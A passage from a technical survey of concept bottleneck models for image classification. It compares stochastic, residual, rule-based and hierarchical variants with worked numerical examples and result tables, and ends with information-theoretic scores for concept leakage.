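Corrections are harder in this design because the corrected concept may come late in the order. Suppose the model samples the belly before the breast. It gives "yellow belly" a probability of 0.3, and "yellow breast" a probability of 0.9 if the belly is yellow and 0.1 if it isn't. When a birdwatcher confirms that the breast is yellow, the model has to update the probability of a yellow belly. Importance sampling does this by drawing many belly values and weighting each by the probability of a yellow breast given that value. The samples with a yellow belly get a total weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and the others get 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the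 probability of a yellow belly rises to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unlabelled binary units to represent concepts missing from the labelled set. A small extra network learns to estimate these units from the labelled concepts alone. For a prediction that depends only on the labelled concepts, the model can use these estimates instead of the values computed from the image.

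The same network can estimate a completeness score, I(Y;C)/I(Y;C,X), the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. In the earlier example with equal numbers of crows, ravens and goldfinches and no concept for size, the concepts provide 0.918 of the 1.585 bits needed to identify the species, so the score is 0.58. A low score indicates that the model needs information beyond the labelled concepts.

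Havasi and colleagues report that the side channel improves accuracy without harming interventions, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists lower intervenability as the channel's drawback. A later experiment with residual units suggests that the size of the channel could matter.

### Concept scores with a shared covariance

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) introduces the stochastic CBM (SCBM), which replaces the sequence with a single joint distribution. For each photograph, the encoder predicts a vector μ of average logits, one per concept, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how errors in the logits vary together. If the encoder underestimates how yellow the breast is, perhaps because of a shadow, it has probably underestimated the belly too, so the two logits have a positive covariance.

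To predict a label, the SCBM draws 100 sets of logits from this distribution, converts each logit into a probability and samples a hard 0 or 1 from it. The label predictor makes a prediction from each set of hard concepts, and the model averages these predictions. All parts train together, using an approximation that lets gradients pass through the hard samples. A penalty discourages unnecessary dependencies between concepts.

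When a person corrects some concepts S, the SCBM updates the logits of the remaining concepts R with the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution:

new μ_R = μ_R + Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · (η_S − μ_S)

new Σ_RR = Σ_RR − Σ_RS · Σ_SS⁻¹ · Σ_SR

Here η_S contains the logits that represent the corrected values. With two concepts, every term is a single number. Suppose the average logits are −1 for "yellow breast" and −0.5 for "yellow belly", both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8. A birdwatcher says the breast is yellow, and the model sets the breast logit to 1.576. This raises the breast logit by 2.576, so the belly logit rises by 0.8 × 2.576, or 2.061.

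| Quantity | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Breast logit | −1 | 1.576 |
| Average belly logit | −0.5 | 1.561 |
| Belly probability at the average logit | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Variance of the belly logit | 1 | 0.36 |

The label predictor receives a hard 1 for the breast and new samples for the belly, most of which are now 1. If the covariance were zero, the probability for the belly would not change. If it were −0.8, as it might be between "yellow breast" and "white belly", the probability of the second concept would fall from 0.38 to 0.07.

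The value 1.576 comes from a rule that Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed for these updates. Koh and colleagues had represented "true" by the 95th percentile of the training logits, but this can shift linked concepts in the wrong direction. If the breast logit is already 3 and the 95th percentile is 2.5, confirming that the breast is yellow lowers its logit by 0.5, and the update then makes a yellow belly less likely. The new rule moves logits only in the direction of the person's answer and keeps them within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. For one concept with a variance of 1, the logit can move by up to 2.576. On CUB, corrections were more effective with this rule than with the percentiles.

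The covariance matrix can be the same for the whole dataset or different for each photograph. A single matrix is easier to inspect, because a user can see which concepts the model links in general. The version with a separate matrix for each photograph was more accurate on CUB and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The number of matrix entries grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to 398,278 for the 892 concepts in the largest experiment.

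| Model | CUB accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Concept calibration error on CUB | Relative prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.72% | 69.73% | 2.44% | 1 |
| CEM without RandInt | 69.60% | 72.24% | 3.25% | 1 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 69.24% | 68.88% | 2.73% | 15 |
| SCBM, global covariance | 68.19% | 70.74% | 2.33% | 1 |
| SCBM, covariance per photograph | 69.87% | 71.66% | 1.85% | 1 |

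Calibration error measures the gap between predicted probabilities and how often the concepts are present. It matters because the main intervention test starts with the concepts whose probabilities are closest to 0.5. The SCBM has the lowest calibration error and avoids the slow sampling of the autoregressive model.

### Accuracy and corrections compared with CEMs

The papers that introduced ProbCBM, ECBM and SCBM all compared their models with a CEM on CUB. The table gives species accuracy before any corrections.

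| Experiment | Image network | CBM | CEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 70.8% | 75.9% | ProbCBM: 71.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 75.9% | 79.6% | ECBM: 81.2% |
| Vandenhirtz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 67.7% (hard) | 69.6% | SCBM: 69.9% |

The CEM's accuracy varies by ten percentage points between experiments, so only comparisons within a row are informative. ProbCBM is clearly less accurate than the CEM. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different aims, since the CEM's joint training encourages its vectors to carry extra information about the species, while ProbCBM's encoder is trained without species labels. The SCBM's lead over the CEM is smaller than the variation between runs.

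Xu and colleagues copied ProbCBM's scores from the ProbCBM paper instead of training it on their larger image network. The copied concept accuracies, 94.6% on CUB and 95.9% on AwA2, are lower than the 95.6% and 97.5% that Kim and colleagues report for their main comparisons. On AwA2, Kim and colleagues also used only the 45 attributes visible in photographs, while Xu and colleagues used all 85. ECBM's lead over ProbCBM therefore doesn't fairly measure the benefit of using energies.

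The ECBM's largest gain is in predicting every concept correctly for a photograph. It gets all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of CUB photographs, compared with 39.6% for the CEM. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that it captures the relations between concepts. But CUB photographs of the same species share concept labels, so a model can also get all 112 right by recognising the species and predicting the concepts assigned to it. The ECBM can do this because its class network recognises species directly and its search adjusts the concepts to fit the species. On CelebA, where each photograph has its own concept labels, its lead over the CEM was much smaller, at 47.8% to 45.7%.

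When Xu and colleagues corrected concepts, the ECBM had more accurate concepts than the other models at every stage but less accurate labels than a CBM or a CEM with RandInt. So propagating a correction to other concepts does not guarantee a better label. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict bottlenecks of CBMs and CEMs, which let a few correct concepts change the label a lot. This explanation fits scalar CBMs, but a CEM's vectors also carry information from the image. More likely, the ECBM's class network keeps favouring the species it originally recognised, regardless of the corrected concepts.

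Vandenhirtz and colleagues found the opposite for their own model. The SCBM's concept and label accuracy both rose faster than the CEM's, especially after only a few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or beat the SCBM only when nearly every concept had been corrected, which they attributed to its independent training on true concept values. However, they trained the CEM without RandInt to avoid comparing models trained for interventions with models that were not. That is reasonable for studying architectures, but the 2022 experiments had already shown that a CEM responds much more weakly to corrections without RandInt, so their results do not show that an SCBM beats a CEM trained the usual way.

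For CIFAR-10, GPT-3 generated the 143 concepts, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labelled each photograph with the ones that applied. The "true" concept values used in the interventions are therefore CLIP's outputs. When concepts were corrected in random order, the first few corrections improved the SCBM's concept accuracy without a matching improvement in its class accuracy, perhaps because CLIP's labels are noisy. On this dataset, the CEM predicted concepts least accurately but classes most accurately, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect is due to leakage.

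In separate experiments in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the CEM scored higher than the SCBM on CelebA (74.7 vs. 72.2) and a pneumothorax dataset (80.1 vs. 78.4), but lower on a version of CUB (56.2 vs. 59.9).

### Adding a residual to scalar concepts

An SCBM can spread a correction from one concept to others, but it cannot supply information that none of the concepts contain. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with the Res-SCBM, which adds 20 unlabelled binary units called the residual. The concept and residual logits share one covariance matrix, so when a person corrects a concept, the update formula can also change the residual. A Hybrid CBM also has unlabelled units, but they stay the same after a correction.

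For example, a residual unit might help identify warblers with yellow undersides. If its covariance with "yellow breast" is 0.8, the correction in the two-concept example would raise the unit's logit by about 2.1, just as it raised the belly logit. The user would see the new belly probability but would not know what the change in the residual unit meant.

The label predictor could still learn to rely on the residual and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Marcou and colleagues add an intervention loss to the training objective. After every labelled concept is set to its true value and the residual is updated to match, this loss penalises the model if it still predicts the wrong label. They based the loss on Espinosa Zarlenga's work on benign leakage, leakage claimed to raise accuracy without harming interventions.

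They compared the models on complete and incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2. The incomplete versions keep 22 of 112 concepts on CUB and 9 of 85 on AwA2, including "stripes", "flippers" and "solitary". All models within a dataset use the same image features and a linear label predictor. The CEM also uses RandInt. The table shows label accuracy without corrections, averaged over three runs.

| Model | CUB | Incomplete CUB | AwA2 | Incomplete AwA2 |
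|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |
| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| SCBM | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without the intervention loss | 70.9% | 64.4% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |

In these experiments, the residual recovers almost all the accuracy that an SCBM loses relative to a CEM on incomplete concept sets, with a much smaller bottleneck than the CEM's. On incomplete CUB, the Res-SCBM passes 42 binary values to the label predictor, while the CEM passes 352 real numbers.

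The Res-SCBM's 3.4-point lead on incomplete CUB is harder to interpret. It seems to come from the intervention loss, because without that loss the model's accuracy is about the same as the CEM's. Marcou and colleagues did not train a CEM with the loss, arguing that RandInt has a similar effect. They also did not include IntCEM.

The SCBM's low scores on incomplete sets show that it makes little use of leakage, although hard samples do not rule leakage out. Suppose an SCBM predicts "raven" with a probability of 0.55 when the wings are black and 0.30 when they are not. If the encoder gives ravens a 0.9 chance of black wings and crows 0.7, the averaged probability of "raven" is 0.525 for ravens and 0.475 for crows. The model then classifies both correctly, even though every concept sample is a 0 or a 1. But the difference is so small that the label loss only weakly trains the encoder to exploit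 it.

Corrections also work well with a residual. On incomplete CUB, the Res-SCBM was more accurate than the CEM after a few corrections. After all corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the CEM but exceeded 90%. A linear classifier given the true concepts reaches only 84.9%, so the residual must still contribute information from the photograph.

The intervention loss is essential when the residual is large. With 500 residual units and without this loss, correcting the concepts barely changed the model's accuracy on incomplete CUB. With the loss, the model responded to corrections about as well as it did with 20 units. Even 20 binary units can form over a million patterns, easily enough to identify 200 species without using any concepts.

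On AwA2, the first few corrections slightly reduced concept accuracy. This also happened to the ordinary SCBM on the complete dataset. One possible cause is that Marcou and colleagues represented corrections with the 5th and 95th percentiles, which can shift linked concepts in the wrong direction when the model is already confident. They also used percentiles for the SCBM baseline, so it lacked the intervention rule that had worked best for it on CUB.

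It is also unclear whether updating the residual makes the corrections effective. The update depends on covariance within a single photograph, which can be small even when a residual unit closely follows a concept across the dataset. For instance, if the network predicts the bird's species with high confidence, the residual unit may have very low variance. With a covariance of 0.05 instead of 0.8, the correction in the earlier example would move the residual logit by only 0.13. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they did not test a version without covariance between concepts and residual units. The intervention loss alone could account for much of the response, since it trains the label predictor to work with true concepts whether or not the residual changes.

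For a user, the main advantage of a Res-SCBM over a CEM is that it keeps the extra information in separate residual units, whereas a CEM mixes it into each concept's vector. In a Res-SCBM, "yellow breast" reaches the label predictor as a 0 or a 1, and its weight for each species is the same in every photograph. But the residual units have no names, and a correction can now change them without the user knowing what they encode.

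## Reading the embeddings: logical rules, geometry and sub-concepts

A CEM trained on CUB shows its user 112 concept probabilities but predicts the species from 1,792 unnamed vector entries. Researchers have tried several ways to make these vectors readable. Some use the vectors only to choose a logical rule, which the user can read. Others have tested whether related concepts have related vectors, or have searched a concept's vectors for finer, unlabelled concepts.

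### Writing a rule for each photograph

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) replaced the CEM's label predictor with logical rules. Its model, the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), uses the embeddings only to write a rule for each photograph and class. A rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "crow if black beak and not large". The DCR then evaluates the rule on the concepts' truth values, which are the probabilities the user sees.

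Each class has two small networks that take one concept embedding at a time. The role network outputs a number φ, which is near 1 if the rule should require the concept to be present and near 0 if the rule should require it to be absent. The relevance network outputs a number ψ, which is near 0 if the rule should leave the concept out. A higher relevance score for one concept lowers the scores of the others, and a temperature setting controls the length of the rules.

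The model then evaluates the rule with fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to values between 0 and 1. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues used, "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not" subtracts from 1. If cᵢ is the truth value of concept i, the calculation is

ℓᵢ = min{max(1 − φᵢ, cᵢ), max(1 − cᵢ, φᵢ)}

rᵢ = max(1 − ψᵢ, ℓᵢ)

ŷ = min(r₁, …, r_k).

The first line measures how well the concept's value agrees with its role. The second raises the result towards 1 if the concept is irrelevant, so the concept can't lower the minimum. The third joins the conditions.

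Suppose the photograph shows a crow whose wings look pale because of glare, and the class is "crow".

| | Black wings | Black beak | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value c | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Role φ | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Relevance ψ | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Agreement ℓ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| After relevance, r | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The score for "crow" is the minimum of the last row, 0.8. Rounding the roles and relevances gives the rule "crow if black beak and not large". The uncertainty about the wings doesn't affect the score because the rule leaves them out. If the truth value of "large" were 1 and the rule stayed the same, the agreement for "large" and the score for "crow" would both fall to 0.05.

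A user can also see which concept to change to get a different answer. Barbiero and colleagues inverted the most relevant concepts one by one and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. They report that DCR did best on three of four datasets, although in their table a decision tree is slightly ahead on one of those three. The tree was far ahead on the fourth, a set of molecules, where DCR's rules contained almost 14 concepts on average and the tree's about 5.

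### What the rules recovered

DCR's AUC was up to about 25% higher than that of interpretable models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, that received only the concepts' truth values. DCR also found the correct rules on tasks where they were known, such as XOR. On XOR, its rounded rules almost always matched the fuzzy ones.

A harder test used pairs of handwritten digits. The training data gave the sum of each pair but not the digits, so Barbiero and colleagues had to work out which learned concept stood for which digit. DCR reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition. The rules DCR learned were correct except for one that made 3 and 6 add up to 8, and it used that rule for only one pair.

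To get this result, they had to force the model to make a definite choice of digit and train a second label predictor that received only the concept probabilities. Without this, they explain, the model could rely on the embeddings alone.

### What the choice of rule can hide

The same worry applies to DCR in general. Its rules contain only named concepts, but the networks that generate them take the full embeddings as input, so the choice of rule can depend on information that no concept covers.

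Suppose the concept set lacks "large", so crows and ravens have the same concept values, but the embedding for "black beak" contains information about size. For a photograph of a raven, the networks could generate the rule "raven if black wings and black beak", whose conditions the bird meets. For a photograph of a crow, they could generate "raven if black wings and no black beak", whose conditions the bird fails, and "crow if black wings and black beak". The model would then separate the two species and give a sensible rule for each prediction, but none of the rules would include size, which decided the result.

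The 2023 results suggest that this happens. DCR's advantage was largest on Dot and CelebA, where the embeddings contain more information than the truth values. In the CelebA test, the model trained on three concepts and then predicted from a partly different set of three. The interpretable models performed close to chance, while DCR still generalised well with rules that contained one concept on average. A single yes-or-no concept gives little information about a face, so much of the information must have come through the choice of rule. Barbiero and colleagues consider this a strength of the method, because the embeddings capture how the old and new concepts are related.

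A user could look for such cases by pooling all the rules that DCR generated for the training data. In the bird example, the pooled rules for "crow" and "raven" would be identical, which would show that something other than the rules separates the two species. But Barbiero and colleagues warn that pooled rules may not match the model's exact reasoning, and a new photograph can produce a rule that isn't in the pool.

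### A fixed book of rules

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) addressed the last problem by fixing the rules before the model is in use. Its Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a short rulebook for each class, with 3 to 20 rules in most of the experiments. Every rule marks each concept as positive, negative or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector takes the input and spreads a total weight of 1 over the rules. The models in the paper's comparison pass on hard concept values, so each rule is either true or false for a given photograph. The score for the class is the total weight on the rules that are true.

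For example, the rulebook for "raven" might contain "black beak and large" and "black wings and large". If the selector weights them 0.7 and 0.3 and the model fails to detect the black beak, only the second rule is true, so the score is 0.3.

During training, an extra term, used for positive examples only, rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to. When the selector picks a rule for a positive example, each concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role in the rule matches its true value in the example, 0.5 if its role is "irrelevant" and 0 if the two conflict. If a rule applies to both large and small birds, "irrelevant" is therefore the best role for size.

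Because the rulebook is finite, an expert can check it in advance. Debot and colleagues verified that a CelebA model never predicts wavy hair for a face it has classified as bald, whichever rule the selector picks. The guarantee covers only the predicted concepts, so the model can still predict wavy hair for a bald person it has not classified as bald. Experts can also add rules. When the rulebook for digit sums was too small, CMR learned a vague rule that covered both 1 + 2 and 3 + 0. After the researchers added a rule for 1 + 2 and resumed training, the vague rule became the correct rule for 3 + 0.

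The rulebook makes hidden information easier to notice, but the selector can still use it. Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce any yes-or-no answer, whatever the concepts are, with just three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that requires the absence of every concept. It picks the first to answer "yes" and whichever of the others is false for the photograph to answer "no". They acknowledge that the selector then acts as a proxy for the label.

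Their trained models sometimes did this. With only one concept on CelebA, each task's rulebook had one rule that was always true and two that could always produce a "no". The model stayed accurate, but Debot and colleagues do not consider these rules meaningful. With 12 concepts, some rules required a person to be both bald and blond, so the selector could use them to answer "no". An expert reading such a rulebook can at least see that the concepts did not decide those answers.

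A user can tell from other rules that the model needed information outside its concepts. When the researchers removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, CMR learned the rule "the sum is 4 if there is a 3". This is correct for 1 + 3, but the selector has to recognise the 1 without a concept for it. With a complete concept set, the selector can work from the concept predictions alone, as it did on the full digit task.

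Debot and colleagues also compared DCR directly with a CEM. The table shows accuracy for every dataset except CUB, where it shows AUC for ten species. A CelebA prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right.

| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | CelebA | CUB (AUC) | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with a multilayer label predictor | 97.4 | 72.5 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 83.7 |
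| CEM | 92.4 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Ordinary network | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

DCR is close to the CEM on digits but much worse on CelebA and the reviews, and its CUB score is no better than chance. The settings may explain part of this, since Debot and colleagues used a different fuzzy logic from the 2023 experiments and a lower temperature than the 2023 CelebA model. Still, DCR's gains over decision trees do not guarantee that it matches a CEM. CMR does much better, and on digits without 0 and 1 it beats the CBM by 22 points, roughly as expected from a selector with access to information about the missing digits.

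Correcting all the concepts on the full digit task raised CMR's accuracy to 100% but DCR's only to 94.1%, so DCR's remaining errors must come from the rules it generated. *CLMN* (2025), a later model for text, also applies role and relevance networks to concept embeddings, but the paper notes that a classifier using only the resulting rules would perform badly because it would not make full use of the feature vectors.

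### Do related concepts have related vectors?

If the embeddings represent what their names suggest, the vector for "yellow head" should be closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) tested this in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*. A CEM computes a new vector for each concept in every photograph, so they obtained a single vector per concept by averaging its embeddings over all the training examples where the concept is present.

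They compared two sets of vectors by their nearest neighbours. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "yellow breast" are yellow belly, yellow throat and yellow crown in one set, and yellow belly, yellow throat and white wings in the other. The overlap is then two out of three. The similarity of the two sets is the average overlap over all concepts. Raman and colleagues used it in four tests:

- Stability compares models that differ only in the random seed for training.
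- Robustness compares a model with one trained on slightly altered data, with noisy images and 1% of the concept labels flipped.
- Responsiveness checks that the neighbours do change when random pixels and coin flips replace the data.
- Faithfulness checks whether concepts with similar effects on the label have similar vectors.

The reference was a set of "label vectors", one for each concept, which list a 1 for every training example where the concept is present and a 0 where it is absent. Two label vectors are close if their concepts usually occur together.

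In the simplest experiment, each handwritten digit always had its own colour, so the nearest neighbour of "2" should have been the colour of the twos. CEM vectors got this right for 87% of concepts, with a standard deviation of 19 points across runs. Label vectors, TCAV and one other method all got 100%. TCAV finds the direction in a trained network's activations that separates examples with a concept from examples without it. On CUB, the CEM and TCAV vectors had low stability and robustness, so retraining the same model could give a concept different neighbours.

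Raman and colleagues call these results surprising, but the architecture probably explains them. Because each concept has its own generators and label weights, a CEM can represent yellow in the third entry for the breast and in the ninth for the belly without increasing its loss. Only the shared scoring function encourages a common layout, so distances between the vectors of different concepts may mean little, even if each vector contains plenty of information about the other concepts. The label vectors also have an advantage because the study defines similarity largely by which concepts occur together, which is exactly what label vectors record. The study therefore gives users a good reason not to interpret distances between a CEM's concepts, but it does not show that the model has failed to learn how concepts are related.

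Raman and colleagues then used the neighbours to fill in concepts that an expert has not corrected. For each one, the method finds its nearest neighbours among the corrected concepts and averages their true values. If the neighbours of "grey tail" are "grey wings" and "grey body", and a birdwatcher has marked both as true, the method sets "grey tail" to 1. If the birdwatcher has marked "grey wings" as true and "grey body" as false, it sets "grey tail" to 0.5. When no neighbour is available, the model keeps its own prediction.

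On CUB, this improved species accuracy when the expert had supplied between 20% and 80% of the concepts and the neighbours came from label vectors. A CEM trained for 50 passes with this method did better than one trained for 100 passes without it. When the CEM's own vectors were used to find the neighbours, accuracy fell by up to 10%. The method is simpler than the stochastic CBM's update, which shifts the prediction for the photograph. This method replaces that prediction with the neighbours' average, so a bird with grey wings and a grey body gets a grey tail even if the photograph clearly shows a white one.

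### Finding finer concepts inside an embedding

The vectors for a single concept may be easier to interpret than distances between concepts. The 2022 plots showed that embeddings for "white wings" form smaller clusters by species. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses such structure to find new concepts. For example, a CEM trained with the label "contains vegetables" may also encode whether the vegetables are onions or carrots.

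Concept Splitting starts with a trained CEM and collects the embeddings of one concept for all the training images. It splits these embeddings by whether the model predicts the concept, and trains a sparse autoencoder on each group. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of features and reconstructs each vector from only a few of them. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, and an image gets that sub-concept's label if it activates the feature strongly enough. To interpret a feature, an expert looks at the images that activate it most.

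The researchers then train a new model, the hierarchical CEM (HiCEM), on the original labels and the discovered ones. It computes a vector and a probability for each sub-concept. The "true" vector of the parent is the sum of its sub-concept vectors, each multiplied by its probability. The parent's own probability is

p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻),

where p⁺ is the highest probability among sub-concepts that imply the parent and p⁻ is the highest among those that rule it out. If the model gives "onions" 0.9, "carrots" 0.2 and the likeliest sub-concept of "no vegetables" 0.3, the probability of vegetables is ½(0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. This assumes that the sub-concepts cover the parent. A kitchen with only leeks would get a low p⁺ if the model had no sub-concept for leeks.

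A user can correct concepts at both levels. If the user marks onions as absent, the model sets their probability to 0. If the user marks them as present, the model sets onions to 1, every other vegetable to 0 and the parent to true. That makes sense for sub-concepts that exclude each other, such as the possible values of a digit, but a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots, and marking onions as present would wrongly set carrots to 0.

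### Checking the discoveries

To test whether the sub-concepts were meaningful, Hill and colleagues withheld a bank of known concepts from the first CEM. They then matched each withheld concept to the best-fitting discovered sub-concept, provided the match had an AUC above 0.7. The next table shows how well the final models predicted the matched concepts on test images. The control is a HiCEM trained without the discovered labels and matched in the same way. PseudoKitchens is a new dataset of computer-generated kitchen images whose exact contents are known.

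| AUC for matched sub-concepts | Digit sums | Shapes | CUB | AwA2 | PseudoKitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCEM with discovered labels | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Control HiCEM | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The discovered labels help on every dataset, although the gain on CUB is small. The researchers left unmatched sub-concepts out of both the evaluation and the final model, so the scores show that Concept Splitting can find known concepts, but not what share of its discoveries a person would recognise. Someone without withheld labels would have to inspect every candidate. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that sparse autoencoders may find features with no clear meaning.

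HiCEMs were at most two percentage points less accurate than CEMs on the main task, for example 74% against 76% on CUB. Correcting sub-concepts usually improved accuracy further, although some corrections had no effect or made it slightly worse. On CUB and PseudoKitchens, these corrections helped more in a HiCEM than in a CEM where the same sub-concepts were ordinary concepts.

ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, has no concept annotations to check the sub-concepts against, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people to evaluate them. The image-text model CLIP had named the sub-concepts automatically. Participants judged whether each name was an example of the parent concept, and whether images with the new label showed what the name described. For comparison, they also judged random words and random images.

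| Question | Discovered sub-concepts | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Is the name an example of the parent, or the same thing? | 67.9% | 4.0% |
| Does the image show the named sub-concept? | 54.8% | 0.9% |

The differences are large, but random words and images are weak baselines. A harder comparison, with other images of the same parent concept, would have tested whether the sub-concept adds any detail. The 67.9% also includes 7.3% of answers that called the two names the same thing, and a sub-concept that repeats its parent isn't useful. Participants said that 38.7% of the labelled images did not show the named sub-concept. Either the label or CLIP's name could be wrong, and the results don't show which.

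The participants judged names and labels but did not use the explanations to predict what the model would do, find its mistakes or correct it. Hill and colleagues suggest another user study on whether the finer choices affect the mental effort of working with the model.

*Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the method to a second level of discovered concepts, still using human labels only for the top level. More levels would give users more names to read, but a name can end up under the wrong parent because Concept Splitting counts a feature as a sub-concept if it occurs only where the model predicts the parent. If the embedding for "white wings" also encodes a hooked beak, the method could list "hooked beak" as a kind of white wing. A HiCEM's label predictor also still receives whole vectors, which can contain information that none of the discovered names describe.

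## Measuring the extra information in concept embeddings

Inspecting the clusters inside an embedding can reveal information that the concept's name does not cover, but it does not measure how much there is. Developers need a number to compare two models or to check whether a change in training helped. Concept accuracy only tests the displayed probability, and the Concept Alignment Score only tests whether an embedding contains its own concept, so neither measures the extra information. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several scores that do. Their results sometimes conflict, partly because some scores are hard to estimate and partly because they define extra information differently.

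### An accurate concept that leaks

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small task in which the label is true if at least one of two concepts is true. For example, the concepts could be "yellow breast" and "yellow belly", and the label "yellow underside". They trained a hard CBM and two soft ones, with concept loss weights of λ = 1 and λ = 0.01. At λ = 1, the probability for the first concept already varied with the label and the other concept. At λ = 0.01, this probability strongly predicted both, and its distribution looked more like the label's than the concept's. The hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 still had essentially the same concept accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5.

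An invented version with exact numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose each colour is present in half of the birds, independently of the other. The model predicts the belly colour perfectly and assigns the breast colour the probabilities in the table. Its label predictor uses only the breast probability and outputs "yes" whenever it is above 0.25.

| Yellow breast | Yellow belly | True label | Breast probability | Predicted label | Label after correcting both |
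|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.1 | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.4 | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Every concept prediction is on the right side of 0.5, and every label is right. But the 0.4 in the second row encodes the colour of the belly, not doubt about the breast. When a birdwatcher correctly sets the breast concept to "not yellow", the information about the belly is lost and the model mislabels a quarter of the birds.

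### The two leakage scores

The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures how much I(Ĉᵢ;Y), the information a learned concept contains about the label, exceeds I(Cᵢ;Y), the information its true value contains about the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures how much the information shared by two learned concepts exceeds the information shared by their true values.

In the example, three quarters of the birds have a yellow underside, so the uncertainty about the label is 0.811 bits. If the breast is yellow, the label is certain. If it is not, the label depends on the belly and one bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the true breast colour provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about the label. The predicted breast probability determines the label completely, so it provides all 0.811 bits. The excess is 0.5 bits, about 62% of the uncertainty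 about the label.

The interconcept excess is also 0.5 bits, because the true colours share no information, but the breast probability reveals the belly colour for the half of the birds without a yellow breast.

Both scores subtract the information found in the true values, because real concepts carry information about each other. Parisini and colleagues give the example of tumour grade (how aggressive a tumour looks under a microscope) and tumour stage (how far the cancer has spread), which are defined separately in clinical practice but correlated. A doctor can therefore infer something about stage even from the true grade. If a model's value for grade contains more information about stage than that, a doctor who reads it as grade alone is misled.

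Researchers disagree about which kind of leakage is worse. Parisini and colleagues consider task leakage the predominant kind and the main obstacle to interpretation. They consider interconcept leakage secondary and note that it can help a model by giving it a second route to the label when one concept prediction is poor. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) instead argues that interconcept leakage is always undesirable, while task leakage could be useful if well controlled, since a model with an incomplete concept set has no other way to be accurate. However, the paper defines task leakage as I(Y;X|C) > 0, which is the condition for an incomplete concept set. This is a property of the dataset. It describes how much a model could gain by leaking, but two models trained on the same data can differ widely in how much they leak.

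### Checking the scores against corrections

Nobody knows the true amount of leakage in a network trained on photographs, so researchers have to check a leakage score against something else. Parisini and colleagues used the accuracy that a model loses when its label predictor receives true concept values. They retrain the label predictor on the true concepts, measure its accuracy, and subtract the original model's accuracy with every concept corrected. In the yellow-underside example, a retrained linear predictor gets every label right and the original gets 75% right, so the loss is 25 percentage points.

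The retrained predictor is a sensible reference point because if a linear predictor cannot solve a task even from the true concepts, both terms are low and the measure does not penalize the model. The result also doesn't depend on the order of the corrections, because it uses only the accuracy after all of them.

The leakage scores were close to zero for hard CBMs, as Parisini and colleagues intended. The correlation between the task score and the intervention loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 across six synthetic settings, and was 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on the skin-lesion image dataset HAM10K. If these are ordinary linear correlations, the task score accounts for about 71% of the variation in intervention loss in the best setting and 24% on HAM10K. The abstract's phrase "strongly predictive" fits the first figure better than the second.

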